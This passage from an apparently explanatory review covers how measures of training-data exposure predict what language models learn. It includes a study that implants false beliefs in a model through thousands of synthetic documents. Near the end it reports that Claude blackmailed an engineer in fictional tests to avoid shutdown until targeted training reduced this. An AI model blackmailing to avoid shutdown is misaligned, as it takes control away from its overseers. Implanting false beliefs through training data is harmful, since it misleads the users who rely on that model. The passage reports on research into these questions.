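| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
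| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The other three models gave similar results. Across all four, a near-duplicate was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of a copy with 10 tokens replaced, and 0.13 to 0.19 with 50 replaced.

Part of this value comes from learning short pieces separately. When Shilov and colleagues scattered the 20-token pieces of a canary at random through the books, a full set of pieces was worth 0.48 of a copy. Keeping the pieces in order with one inserted token between them raised the value to 0.83, so the model also learned connections across the inserted tokens.

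Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. A canary with 15 random words in it is partly nonsense, yet it counted for more than any of the paraphrases. Paraphrases also counted for more when they overlapped more with the original. Llama 3's paraphrases shared an average of 8 four-token sequences with the canary and counted for the least, GPT-4o's shared 29 and counted for the most, and a third model's fell in between on both measures.

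These weights can turn an exact count into a better estimate of the dose. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each from SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They found roughly 4,000 further versions of each passage within 14 edits. Versions that close are worth between 0.6 and 1.0 of a copy, so even at the low end, such a passage would count as about 3,400 exact copies. This assumes that weights measured with ten copies still hold with thousands, which the experiment did not test. Heavily copied passages are also a special case, because some come from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which change little except the name and a few details.

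Near-duplicates may also have distorted the dose curves from natural text. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) examined the Pile, the corpus that Carlini and colleagues used for their logarithmic curve. Almost 30% of the duplicated sequences had a near-duplicate with at most four tokens replaced, and 10% had at least as many near-duplicates as exact duplicates. The ratio of near-duplicates to exact copies varies from sequence to sequence, so sequences with the same number of exact copies received different doses. If the ratio were constant, a logarithmic curve would keep its shape and only shift sideways.

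Carlini and colleagues also seem to have been right to suspect that slightly different copies had escaped deduplication. In SlimPajama, removing every exact match of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits of each heavily copied passage.

Shilov and colleagues further trained existing models with at most 2.7 billion parameters. They acknowledge that larger models trained from scratch might respond more to meaning.

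### Duplicates as a property of the model

There is some evidence that they do. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared documents by the changes they make to a model's parameters, and ignored the wording. They computed the gradient $g(x)$ of the average loss on each document $x$. The similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

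$$\text{sim}(x,x') = \frac{g(x)\cdot g(x')}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(x')\|}$$

A similarity of 1 means that training on either document moves the parameters in the same direction, and 0 means that the two directions are perpendicular. If the two gradients are equally long, a small training step on $x'$ lowers the loss on $x$ by this fraction of the reduction from the same step on $x$ itself. The cosine is therefore roughly the number of copies of $x$ that one copy of $x'$ is equivalent to. Influence functions, covered in the section on gradient influence, also build on the inner product of gradients.

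Kazdan and colleagues translated 1,000 educational web pages into Chinese, French and German. In weaker models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English pages, because the language of the text dominated the gradient. In more capable models, a page and its translation had clearly more similar gradients than unrelated pages did. This difference also emerged over the course of training, and it took fewer steps in larger models.

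We can therefore call two documents effective duplicates for a given model, at tolerance $\varepsilon$, if their similarity in that model is at least $1-\varepsilon$. A page and its translation might have a similarity of 0.1 in a small model and 0.85 in a large one. At a tolerance of 0.2, they would be duplicates only for the large model, so the number of duplicates in the corpus would depend on the model.

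Kazdan and colleagues then asked how much independent information a corpus gives a model if many of its documents mean the same thing. They considered $n$ documents that each express one of $K$ equally common meanings. They subtracted the average gradient of all documents from each document's gradient, then split the remainder into a part that comes from the meaning and a part that comes from the wording. The meaning part accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of the remainder's squared length. The gradients of two wordings of the same meaning then have an expected similarity of about $\rho$, and those of unrelated documents have a similarity of about 0.

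If all the documents were independent, averaging $n$ gradients would reduce their random variation from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/n$. But any two documents have a 1 in $K$ chance of sharing a meaning, and the part that they share does not average out. The variation that remains is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{\rho\,(n-1)}{K}\right)$$

which is what a smaller number of independent documents would leave. That number is the effective sample size:

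$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

In a made-up example with a million meanings, $\rho$ is 0.05 for a weak model and 0.5 for a strong one. Exact copies have a $\rho$ of 1 in any model.

| Documents | Effective, weak model | Effective, strong model | Effective, exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.95 million | 0.67 million | 0.50 million |
| 10 million | 6.7 million | 1.7 million | 0.91 million |
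| 100 million | 16.7 million | 2.0 million | 0.99 million |

The effective size cannot exceed $K/\rho$, which is 20 million for the weak model and 2 million for the strong one. Increasing the number of documents from 10 million to 100 million gives the weak model 2.5 times as much independent data, but gives the strong model only about 18% more.

The same overlap that reduces the effective size of the corpus increases the dose of each meaning in it. Training on the 64 paraphrases of a made-up biography from the first section would prepare the weak model for a 65th wording about as well as 3 exact copies of that wording (64 × 0.05), and the strong model about as well as 32. This first-order estimate ignores how the gradients change as the model learns, but it shows why document count could predict learning better in large models than in small ones.

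The gradient measurements are direct, but the evidence about training is weaker. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates, so they trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on exact repeats, drawing documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models, and the harm grew with model size. But the larger models also trained on more documents, so each document was repeated more often.

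Kazdan and colleagues found that the number of repeats did not fully explain the extra harm, and they attribute part of it to $\rho$ rising with scale. That explanation doesn't fit the experiment, because an exact copy has the same gradient as the original in a model of any size, and their derivation applies $\rho$ only to different wordings. Perhaps larger models memorize more from each repeat.

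Large corpora seem to contain more documents with nearly the same meaning than small ones would suggest. Kazdan and colleagues converted 192 million web documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and found each document's closest match in samples of different sizes. Up to about a million documents, the matches got closer at a steady, predictable rate as the samples grew. Past 10 million, they got closer much faster. In a corpus of synthetic text, this speedup came at a tenth of the size.

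In practice, counting semantic duplicates still requires judging each pair. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes using embeddings to find possible restatements of benchmark questions in Olmo 3's training corpus and a language model to judge them. The model recognized at least 96% of the pairs that the researchers had labeled exact or equivalent. But when one programming problem was only a part of the other, it missed 16.5% to 30.4% of the pairs, depending on the source. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool that tolerates changes in wording, lists 36 benchmark items that only this looser kind of search flagged.

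### When rewording helps

For the corpus as a whole, Kazdan and colleagues treat documents with the same meaning as waste. Someone who wants a model to learn one particular thing may see them as the best kind of repeat, because they teach the content without tying it to one wording. (Hubble includes models trained on paraphrases, which the section on token share covers.)

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, compared exact repeats with paraphrases, using research papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after OLMo 2's training data ends. At every training step, the model received these documents along with general web text. One version of the experiment repeated the original documents, and another cycled through each original and nine paraphrases of it.

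With small batches, repeating the original documents improved the model's answers for about 20 exposures, but then its ability to draw inferences from the documents got sharply worse. With paraphrases, the improvement continued to about 40 exposures. This advantage appeared only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, while paraphrases slightly harmed a 1-billion-parameter model.

The advantage of paraphrases also shrank as batches grew. At 256 sequences per batch, repeated originals did nearly as well as paraphrases on inference, and slightly better on facts in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. A larger batch puts more general text alongside the same documents, so it lowers their token share without changing their repetition count. Lee and colleagues think this extra text prevents overfitting, as the paraphrases do. If so, the harm from repetition depends on token share as well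 as repetition count.

Lee and colleagues use batch size to explain why two earlier experiments had conflicting results. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained with 96 sequences per batch and found that paraphrases raised the recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues trained with 2,048 sequences per batch and found that paraphrases made factual learning worse. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including sequence length.

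More thorough rewriting helped even in large batches. Lee and colleagues had a language model turn each document into what they call auxiliary views: a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then resumed OLMo 2's original pretraining for 100 steps at its usual batch size of 1,024. Every version of the experiment used the same number of tokens for the material.

| Material in training | Log-probability of the exact phrase | Multiple choice, facts | Multiple choice, inferences |
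|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals only | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Of the four trained models, the one trained only on auxiliary views was the best at choosing correct answers and the worst at predicting the original phrase. Its training data contained those phrases less often than the originals did. So exact repetition is the better measure of exposure for predicting the phrase, while the number of different treatments is better for answering questions about the content. As with paraphrases, the benefit of auxiliary views was small at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

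### Reciting a fact and using it

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can both state a fact and use it. They invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models on one fact at a time. One condition used the same statement in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

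Two graders scored each answer. The strict grader required the right conclusion, for instance that a container made of this metal would melt if someone filled it with liquid nitrogen. The lenient grader also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. After training on repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points above strict ones, so the models often stated the fact without being able to apply it. The gap was only 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples.

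Extending the repeated-statement training from 24 steps to 192 did not close the gap or consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. At 192 steps, replacing the repeated statement with 24 different prompts cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, even though these prompts only asked for the fact or restated it.

Varied examples also caused less forgetting of other facts. After learning twenty facts in a row, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones if all the training had used repeated statements, and 46% if it had used varied examples. Forgetting depended on how the later facts were trained, and the form in which the model had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference. However, 24 steps on one sentence change the parameters more than 24 steps on varied examples do, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. The smaller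 changes from varied examples may explain some of the reduction in forgetting.

Some of the benefit of variety may be unrelated to the fact being learned. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of fictional countries. One copy trained on plain statements, and the other on the same facts in five forms, such as questions and dialogues. Both copies then received identical training on new capitals, all written as plain statements.

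Both models completed the statements about the new capitals almost perfectly. When the prompt was a list entry ending in a colon, a form neither had trained on, the first model was right 0% of the time and the second 97.7%. Quadrupling the training on the new facts left the first model at 0%. Earlier practice with currencies instead of capitals helped nearly as much, and even practice with wrong answers helped a good deal.

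The two models had the same repetition count, document count and token share for the new facts, and no measure of exposure to those facts alone could predict the difference between the models. The result probably applies less to general-purpose models, which have already trained on questions in many forms, although the Qwen3 models had too and still needed varied examples to use a new fact.

### How many documents implant a false claim

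O'Neill and colleagues needed only 24 examples per fact, but other experiments have needed thousands. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on false claims, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote up to 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook chapters from a world where the claim is true. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

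Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The model typically began to answer in line with the claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. More documents helped for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. The contrast with O'Neill and colleagues' 24 examples shows how much the number depends on the setup. O'Neill and colleagues trained on one sentence-length fact at a time, in batches of a single example, whereas Slocum and colleagues implanted a detailed story in a much larger model.

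More documents also meant more training steps, so Slocum and colleagues ran a second test in which they kept the number of steps fixed and made more passes over fewer unique documents. They could cut the number of unique documents substantially without weakening the effect for the more plausible claims, but not for the least plausible ones. On one of the least plausible claims, the share of answers in line with the claim fell from 80% to 50% when 2,000 documents repeated 20 times replaced 40,000 different ones. Plausible claims therefore seem to need a certain amount of training, whether or not the documents repeat, while implausible claims also need many different documents.

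In a third test, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how much they differed. The sets ranged from 40,000 paraphrases of a single description of the fictional world to documents from many different writing prompts. The model's answers to direct questions about the claim were about the same either way, but more varied documents made it much better at using the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The paraphrases count as about 40,000 documents under exact matching, but as one under a rule that merges texts with the same meaning.

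## Counting the documents that mention something

Nobody can read billions of documents to find the ones that state a particular fact, so researchers estimate how many there are by using software to count something easier to detect, usually documents that name the people, places or things involved. The estimate depends on the matching rule as well as the corpus.

### Matching a document to a fact

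Four common counting rules would treat the following texts differently when applied to the fact that the poet Dante was born in Florence. A linked mention is an expression that software has traced to a particular person, place or thing, however the text words it.

| Text | Exact phrase "Dante was born in Florence" | Both names in one sentence | Both names in one document | Linked mentions of both |
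|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dante was born in Florence." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Dante never returned to Florence." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Florence Nightingale read Dante." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Alighieri's birthplace was Firenze." | No | No | No | Yes |
| "He was born there", in an article that names Dante and Florence in other sentences | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first, fourth and fifth texts state the fact. Searching for the exact phrase finds only the first. Counting linked mentions finds all three, but also includes the sentence about never returning, because the count doesn't depend on how the text relates the two names.

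Exact-phrase counts, also called n-gram counts, change with small details of the search. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) used infini-gram to count mentions of academic papers in training corpora. Changing the capitalization of the titles reduced the average count to nearly zero for most groups of papers with up to about 1,000 citations. Infini-gram can also search for two phrases together, but only within 1,000 tokens of each other. It returns an estimate if either phrase occurs more than 500,000 times, according to *Counting Clues* (2025).

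Much of the later work on facts starts from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which is separate from the deduplication paper with the same first author. Kandpal's team ran entity-linking software over 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a 128-processor machine. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mentioned both the question's main entity and the answer. Accuracy rose steeply with this count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents matched and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

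Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents that mentioned both the question entity and the answer entity. Of these, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help. A count of 100 therefore corresponds to about 33 documents that state the fact. Counting documents that mention both entities still worked better than counting documents that mention either one alone. Single-entity counts also tracked accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times.

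A pipeline like this one also counts every reprint separately, so published frequencies of facts usually mix document counts with repetition counts.

### What better matching changes

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) built a corpus in which they could trace nearly every mention of an entity. They split English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens) into 10.5 million passages that the model processes separately, and they identified mentions in three ways. Wikipedia's own hyperlinks supplied 115 million. Entity-linking software, which uses the surrounding text to determine whether "Buffalo" means the city or the football team, supplied 203 million. A program that groups expressions referring to the same thing, such as "the Bills" and "the team", supplied 310 million. Many of these mentions overlap, so the total is about 400 million.

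To compare linked mentions with name searches, Gottesman and colleagues took 1,000 entities and had a language model judge whether the retrieved passages were about them. Linked mentions found more correct passages than the various name searches for 66% to 80% of the entities. More than 97% of the passages found through linked mentions were correct, however many were retrieved. The figure fell to 84% for a search on the standard name and to 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included nicknames. Adding nicknames made name searches worse overall, because the extra false matches outweighed the extra correct ones.

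They then trained 12 models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters on the corpus, making one to six passes over the data. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked the largest model's accuracy best, ahead of counts of either entity alone and Wikipedia page views, a common stand-in for popularity. The comparison did not include name-search counts of the same pairs, so it doesn't show how much the better matching improved the prediction.

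Gottesman and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and grouped facts by how many passages had mentioned both of a fact's entities since the last test. They counted a fact as learned if the model correctly answered at least one question about it. The model learned frequent facts more often, as expected, but it also forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000 passages and learned 8% of those with 1 to 10.

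The model had learned more of the frequent facts, so it had more of them to forget. Some of the losses may also be borderline answers that flipped back and forth between tests. The gains on rare facts are harder to explain by document count. Timing doesn't offer a simple explanation either, because the model learned the most facts in the last 20,000 steps, when its learning rate was lowest.

How the passages refer to the entities may matter. Among facts with more than 1,000 passages, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of training steps that named both entities explicitly, rather than using "he" or "the 47th president". This comparison wasn't possible for the rarest facts because every step named both entities explicitly. Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing indirect mentions with names and retraining, which would test whether the wording causes the difference.

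The count also predicted how easily a false statement in the prompt could change the model's answer. When a prompt began with a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome," the model was most likely to adopt it if the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in the training data.

### Recall across languages, architectures and names

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. For each fact in each language, they counted the documents containing both the subject and the answer. After 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the logarithm of this count was only weakly correlated with the probability of correct recall. The correlation was 0.95 by 30,000 steps, or about 125 billion tokens, and 0.93 at 400,000 steps.

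These correlations pool many facts at each frequency, which averages out the differences between individual facts. Predicting whether a model will recall a particular fact is much harder. Liu and colleagues looked for the document count in each language that best separated recalled facts from the rest. In English, the best threshold of 108 documents classified 82% of facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have done almost as well.

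The best threshold was 12 documents in Spanish and 3,485 in Arabic. The difference is partly because languages with the same alphabet share spellings. "France" and "Paris" look the same in English and French, so a search for them can't separate the two languages. Liu and colleagues also found that the model could recall some facts that were rare in a language such as Catalan because they were common in English. Most of these facts involved names. Counting documents in only one language misses this exposure, but counting them in all languages would overstate it, because most facts did not carry over.

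The number of documents needed also varies with the type of model. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with four different architectures on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted sentences containing both names or known aliases, and fitted the probability of a correct multiple-choice answer after $x$ such sentences to

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

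Here $L_0$ is the error that remains however many sentences match a fact, $x_0$ sets the accuracy on facts with no matching sentence, and $\alpha$ measures how much a model gains from additional sentences. The fit gave $L_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 0.88$, so the models would get 12% of facts right with no matching sentence. The value of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.084 for the smaller GPT-2-style model to 0.120 for the larger Llama-style one. At those values, doubling the number of sentences cuts the error rate by only 6% to 8%.

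This curve underestimates accuracy on common facts. For the smaller Llama-style model, it predicts 57% at 1,000 sentences and 73% at 100,000, but the model was right on 89% of the facts with at least 1,024 sentences. The models differed mostly on rarer facts. Below 1,024 sentences, the larger model of each architecture always beat the smaller one, and the Llama-style models beat the others of similar size. Above that level, size made no consistent difference.

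A model can also answer a question about a subject correctly under one name but not another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions with different names for the subject. Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ but answered that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, is an actor. Accuracy rose with the frequency of the name used in the question, and often also with the total frequency of the subject under all its names. Documents that use another name therefore seem to help, but they don't fully replace documents that use the name in the question.

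Popularity matters much less when the test resembles the original text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) first gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact, then asked about the fact without the passage, including questions that reversed its direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts when given the passage. Without it, and without step-by-step reasoning, they failed on 25% to 33%. The strongest models' scores on popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points on the first test, but often by more than 25 on the second. A document count could therefore predict well whether a model can answer a question without the passage, but poorly whether it has stored the fact.

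Some studies use proxies that are less directly tied to the fact itself. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for academic references on 24 topics and used the number of published works on each topic as a stand-in for its frequency in training. This number and model size together explained 60% of the variation in the references' accuracy across 16 models. But a topic with more publications also has more papers that a model could cite, so the number doesn't measure how often the model saw any one of them. *MemoReason* (2026) averaged the frequencies of all the names in a document and found no clear relationship between this average and how much a model's accuracy fell when fictitious names replaced the originals (correlation −0.10, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.03).

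### From correlation to cause

Frequent facts appear in more kinds of text than rare ones, and the section on paraphrases gave evidence that variety helps by itself. They may also be simpler. Timing gives them another advantage, because their first appearance tends to come earlier in training and their last appearance later. If a fact's $n$ documents fall at random points in a single pass, the first comes on average $1/(n+1)$ of the way through training and the last $n/(n+1)$ of the way through. A fact with one document appears on average at the halfway point, while a fact with 99 appears on average first at 1% and last at 99%.

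Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and found that people did best on those questions. The people had the relevant text in front of them, so the result shows only that the questions were easy to answer from a page. It doesn't measure how hard the facts are to memorize.

They also ran a counterfactual experiment, in which they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus called C4, selected 100 trivia questions at each level of frequency, removed every matching document, and trained another model on what remained. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents. It changed little on questions that had few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, because the removed documents made up about 30% of the corpus.

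This is good evidence that the matching documents, taken together, are why the model knew the answers. It is weaker evidence that the number of documents matters, because the experiment only compared all of them with none. If ten varied and clearly written documents were enough and the other 990 added nothing, removing all 1,000 would have had the same effect. To test the effect of the count, an experiment would need to remove documents at random and leave different numbers in place.

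Elazar and colleagues tried to get a causal estimate without retraining. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, drew a diagram of which variables they thought influence which others, and used it to decide what to hold constant. If $Z$ stands for the variables that affect both the data statistic $X$ and the model's answer $Y$, the effect of setting $X$ is

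$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

This means comparing cases that have the same $Z$ but different $X$, then averaging over the values of $Z$. Across 32 models, they found that how often a subject and an answer appear together affects what the model answers, even when the question is about a different relation. For example, Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but Chicago was the place that appeared most often with his name in the training data. Documents linking him with Chicago could make the model more likely to get his birthplace wrong. The estimate depends on the diagram being correct, though, and the diagram has no variable for when a fact appears in training.

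A more direct method is to change the frequencies and train again. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models from scratch on web text plus practice sentences about which of two countries is larger. Ordinary text mentions some countries far more often than others. In OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Early in training, the models picked whichever country they had seen more often, which is reasonable because larger countries do get more mentions. When the researchers resampled the text so that all countries appeared about equally often, this preference became much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner.

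So the frequency of a name can cause a model to choose it, which means some correct answers about famous things may be lucky guesses. Resampling also changes which passages the model trains on, so frequency isn't quite the only difference between the runs.

Invented facts, such as the Hubble biographies and the false claims implanted by Slocum and colleagues, offer the most control. *Facts in Stats* (2025) uses a table that sets which facts appear in which sentence templates, so the variety of contexts can vary independently of the number of exposures. But synthetic documents may be more uniform and more explicit than the documents from which a model learns most of what it knows.

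### Concepts that documents rarely name

Mentions of an abstract concept such as irony are harder to count than mentions of a fact, because the concept has no subject and answer to search for. A search for the word "irony" can miss ironic documents that never use it and return dictionary entries that define it without being ironic.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the frequency of a concept's name predicts when models acquire it. The researchers used 1,270 criteria for judging text, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model labeled texts according to a criterion, and another had to work out the criterion from the labeled examples. The researchers then applied the second model's version to new texts and compared the labels. They did this with 14 models of up to 73 billion parameters to see how the results changed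 with capability.

The frequency of the words in a concept's name did not correlate with how early models acquired the concept. Models acquired some concepts much earlier than the frequency of their names would suggest, and acquired others late even though their names were common, such as "active voice". Once Spangher and colleagues took exposure into account, a concept's number of synonyms did not matter either.

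The conclusion that exposure alone does not explain the order is based on counts of the concepts' names. The phrase "active voice" mostly appears in writing advice, while sentences in the active voice appear in nearly every document, so counting the name could miss almost all of the text from which a model might learn the concept. Some concepts may also be harder to learn than others at any level of exposure. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to decide which texts illustrate each concept and then count them.

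### Examples of a behavior and reasons for it

For a disposition such as honesty, it is even less clear which documents to count. Essays about honesty and stories in which someone admits a mistake both seem relevant, and a transcript in which a chatbot gives a user bad news might be too. An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggests that counting only examples that look like the situation in which the model should behave well leaves out some of the most effective documents.

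In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it took the harmful option across three such tests.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
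| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set's examples, about 10,000 of them, showed almost exactly the right behavior but made only a small difference, while adding better reasoning to the responses made a large one. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap. Document count therefore fails the test of holding one unit fixed, at least if every transcript counts equally.

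The advice conversations worked as well as 28 times as much data that resembled the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so a count of examples of an AI resisting temptation would be zero. The quality of the advice also mattered. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate of harmful actions rose from about 1% to 19%.

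Training on scenarios that resembled the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on the advice conversations did best on an older version of those audits. If the test had been the only measure, 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios and 3 million tokens of advice would have looked equally good.

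Documents that were not conversations also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, few of which had anything to do with the test. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good responses. The researchers don't know which features of the stories were responsible. They suspect portraying good psychological health was important, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

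Documents that a model sees before fine-tuning can also change what it learns from the fine-tuning examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents discussed different specifications.

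## Share of training tokens

A document count doesn't account for the size of the corpus. Ten thousand chemistry documents are counted the same way in a corpus of a million documents as in a corpus of a billion. Token share matters because training lowers the average loss over all the tokens, and the chemistry documents' share of the tokens is their weight in that average. If they make up 1% of the tokens, improving their loss by 1 nat per token lowers the average by 0.01 nats. If they make up 0.01%, the same improvement lowers it by only 0.0001 nats. A model has a limited number of parameters and can't learn everything in a large corpus, so using them on material with a tiny share may lower the average loss less than using them on other material.

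### A critical share

Gu, Lyu and colleagues tested this with invented biographies in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Every time a biography appeared in training, its sentences were in a new order, and each used one of five wordings at random. The rest of the training data was educational web text. A detail counted as learned if the model completed a sentence about it with exactly the right answer.

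A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, including 320,000 biographies, learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the tokens. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share but reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed the same kind of jump. Accuracy also jumped as model size increased with the share held fixed.

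More training barely helped below the critical share. Gu and colleagues extended the 20% runs to 16 times the original length for the smaller model and four times for the larger one. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times in one extended run and about 200 times in the other, but accuracy stayed near zero in both.

They also trained 70-million-parameter models on 16, 32 and 64 billion tokens, of which biographies made up 80%, 40% and 20% respectively, so each biography appeared about 400 times in every run. The models learned the biographies at the two higher shares but not at 20%, so repetition count is not an adequate unit for predicting whether a model learns these facts.

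If only the number of repetitions mattered, halving the share would double the training needed, because the model would take twice as many tokens to reach the same count. This held at shares above 40%, but below that, the training needed grew much faster as the share fell. Gu and colleagues fitted curves to the runs at 30% and above, and the run at 25% took more than twice as long as even an exponential curve predicted.

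The threshold also appears when models learn to calculate. Gu and colleagues replaced the web pages about slope in a mathematics corpus with worked examples that calculate the slope between two random points, then mixed the corpus with web text. Accuracy on new slope problems jumped when the mathematics corpus reached a critical share of the mix, and when the model reached a critical size.

### The knapsack argument

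A model can store a limited amount of information, which Allen-Zhu and Li measured at about 2 bits per parameter. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, where the best use of this capacity is to store the information that lowers the average loss most per bit.

Storing one bit about a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up. If the fact comes up $f$ times per training token, that bit lowers the average loss by $f$. The value of a bit about web text depends on how much the model has already learned. It learns the most useful patterns first, so each further bit is worth less. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $E + A/M^{\alpha}$. One more bit then lowers it by $\alpha A/M^{\alpha+1}$. If biographies have a token share of $s$, their facts are worth storing when

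$$f > (1-s)\,\frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

All the biographies appear equally often, so they all become worth storing at the same point, and accuracy jumps. Below that point, storing web text is a better use of every bit, even if the model has ample capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model could store about 140 million bits, or more than 400 per biography, while five details chosen from lists probably take fewer than 100. If the training data consisted only of biographies, no other text would compete for capacity, and the number of facts learned would rise in proportion to capacity.

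The inequality does not include the length of training, which would explain why longer runs didn't help. However, the argument assumes that the model uses its capacity as well as possible, which real training may not do. Forgetting between repetitions, which the section on retention covers, could also produce a threshold.

The argument does make a prediction that researchers can test. When the biographies are a small part of the corpus, the frequency needed should fall with model size as

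$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

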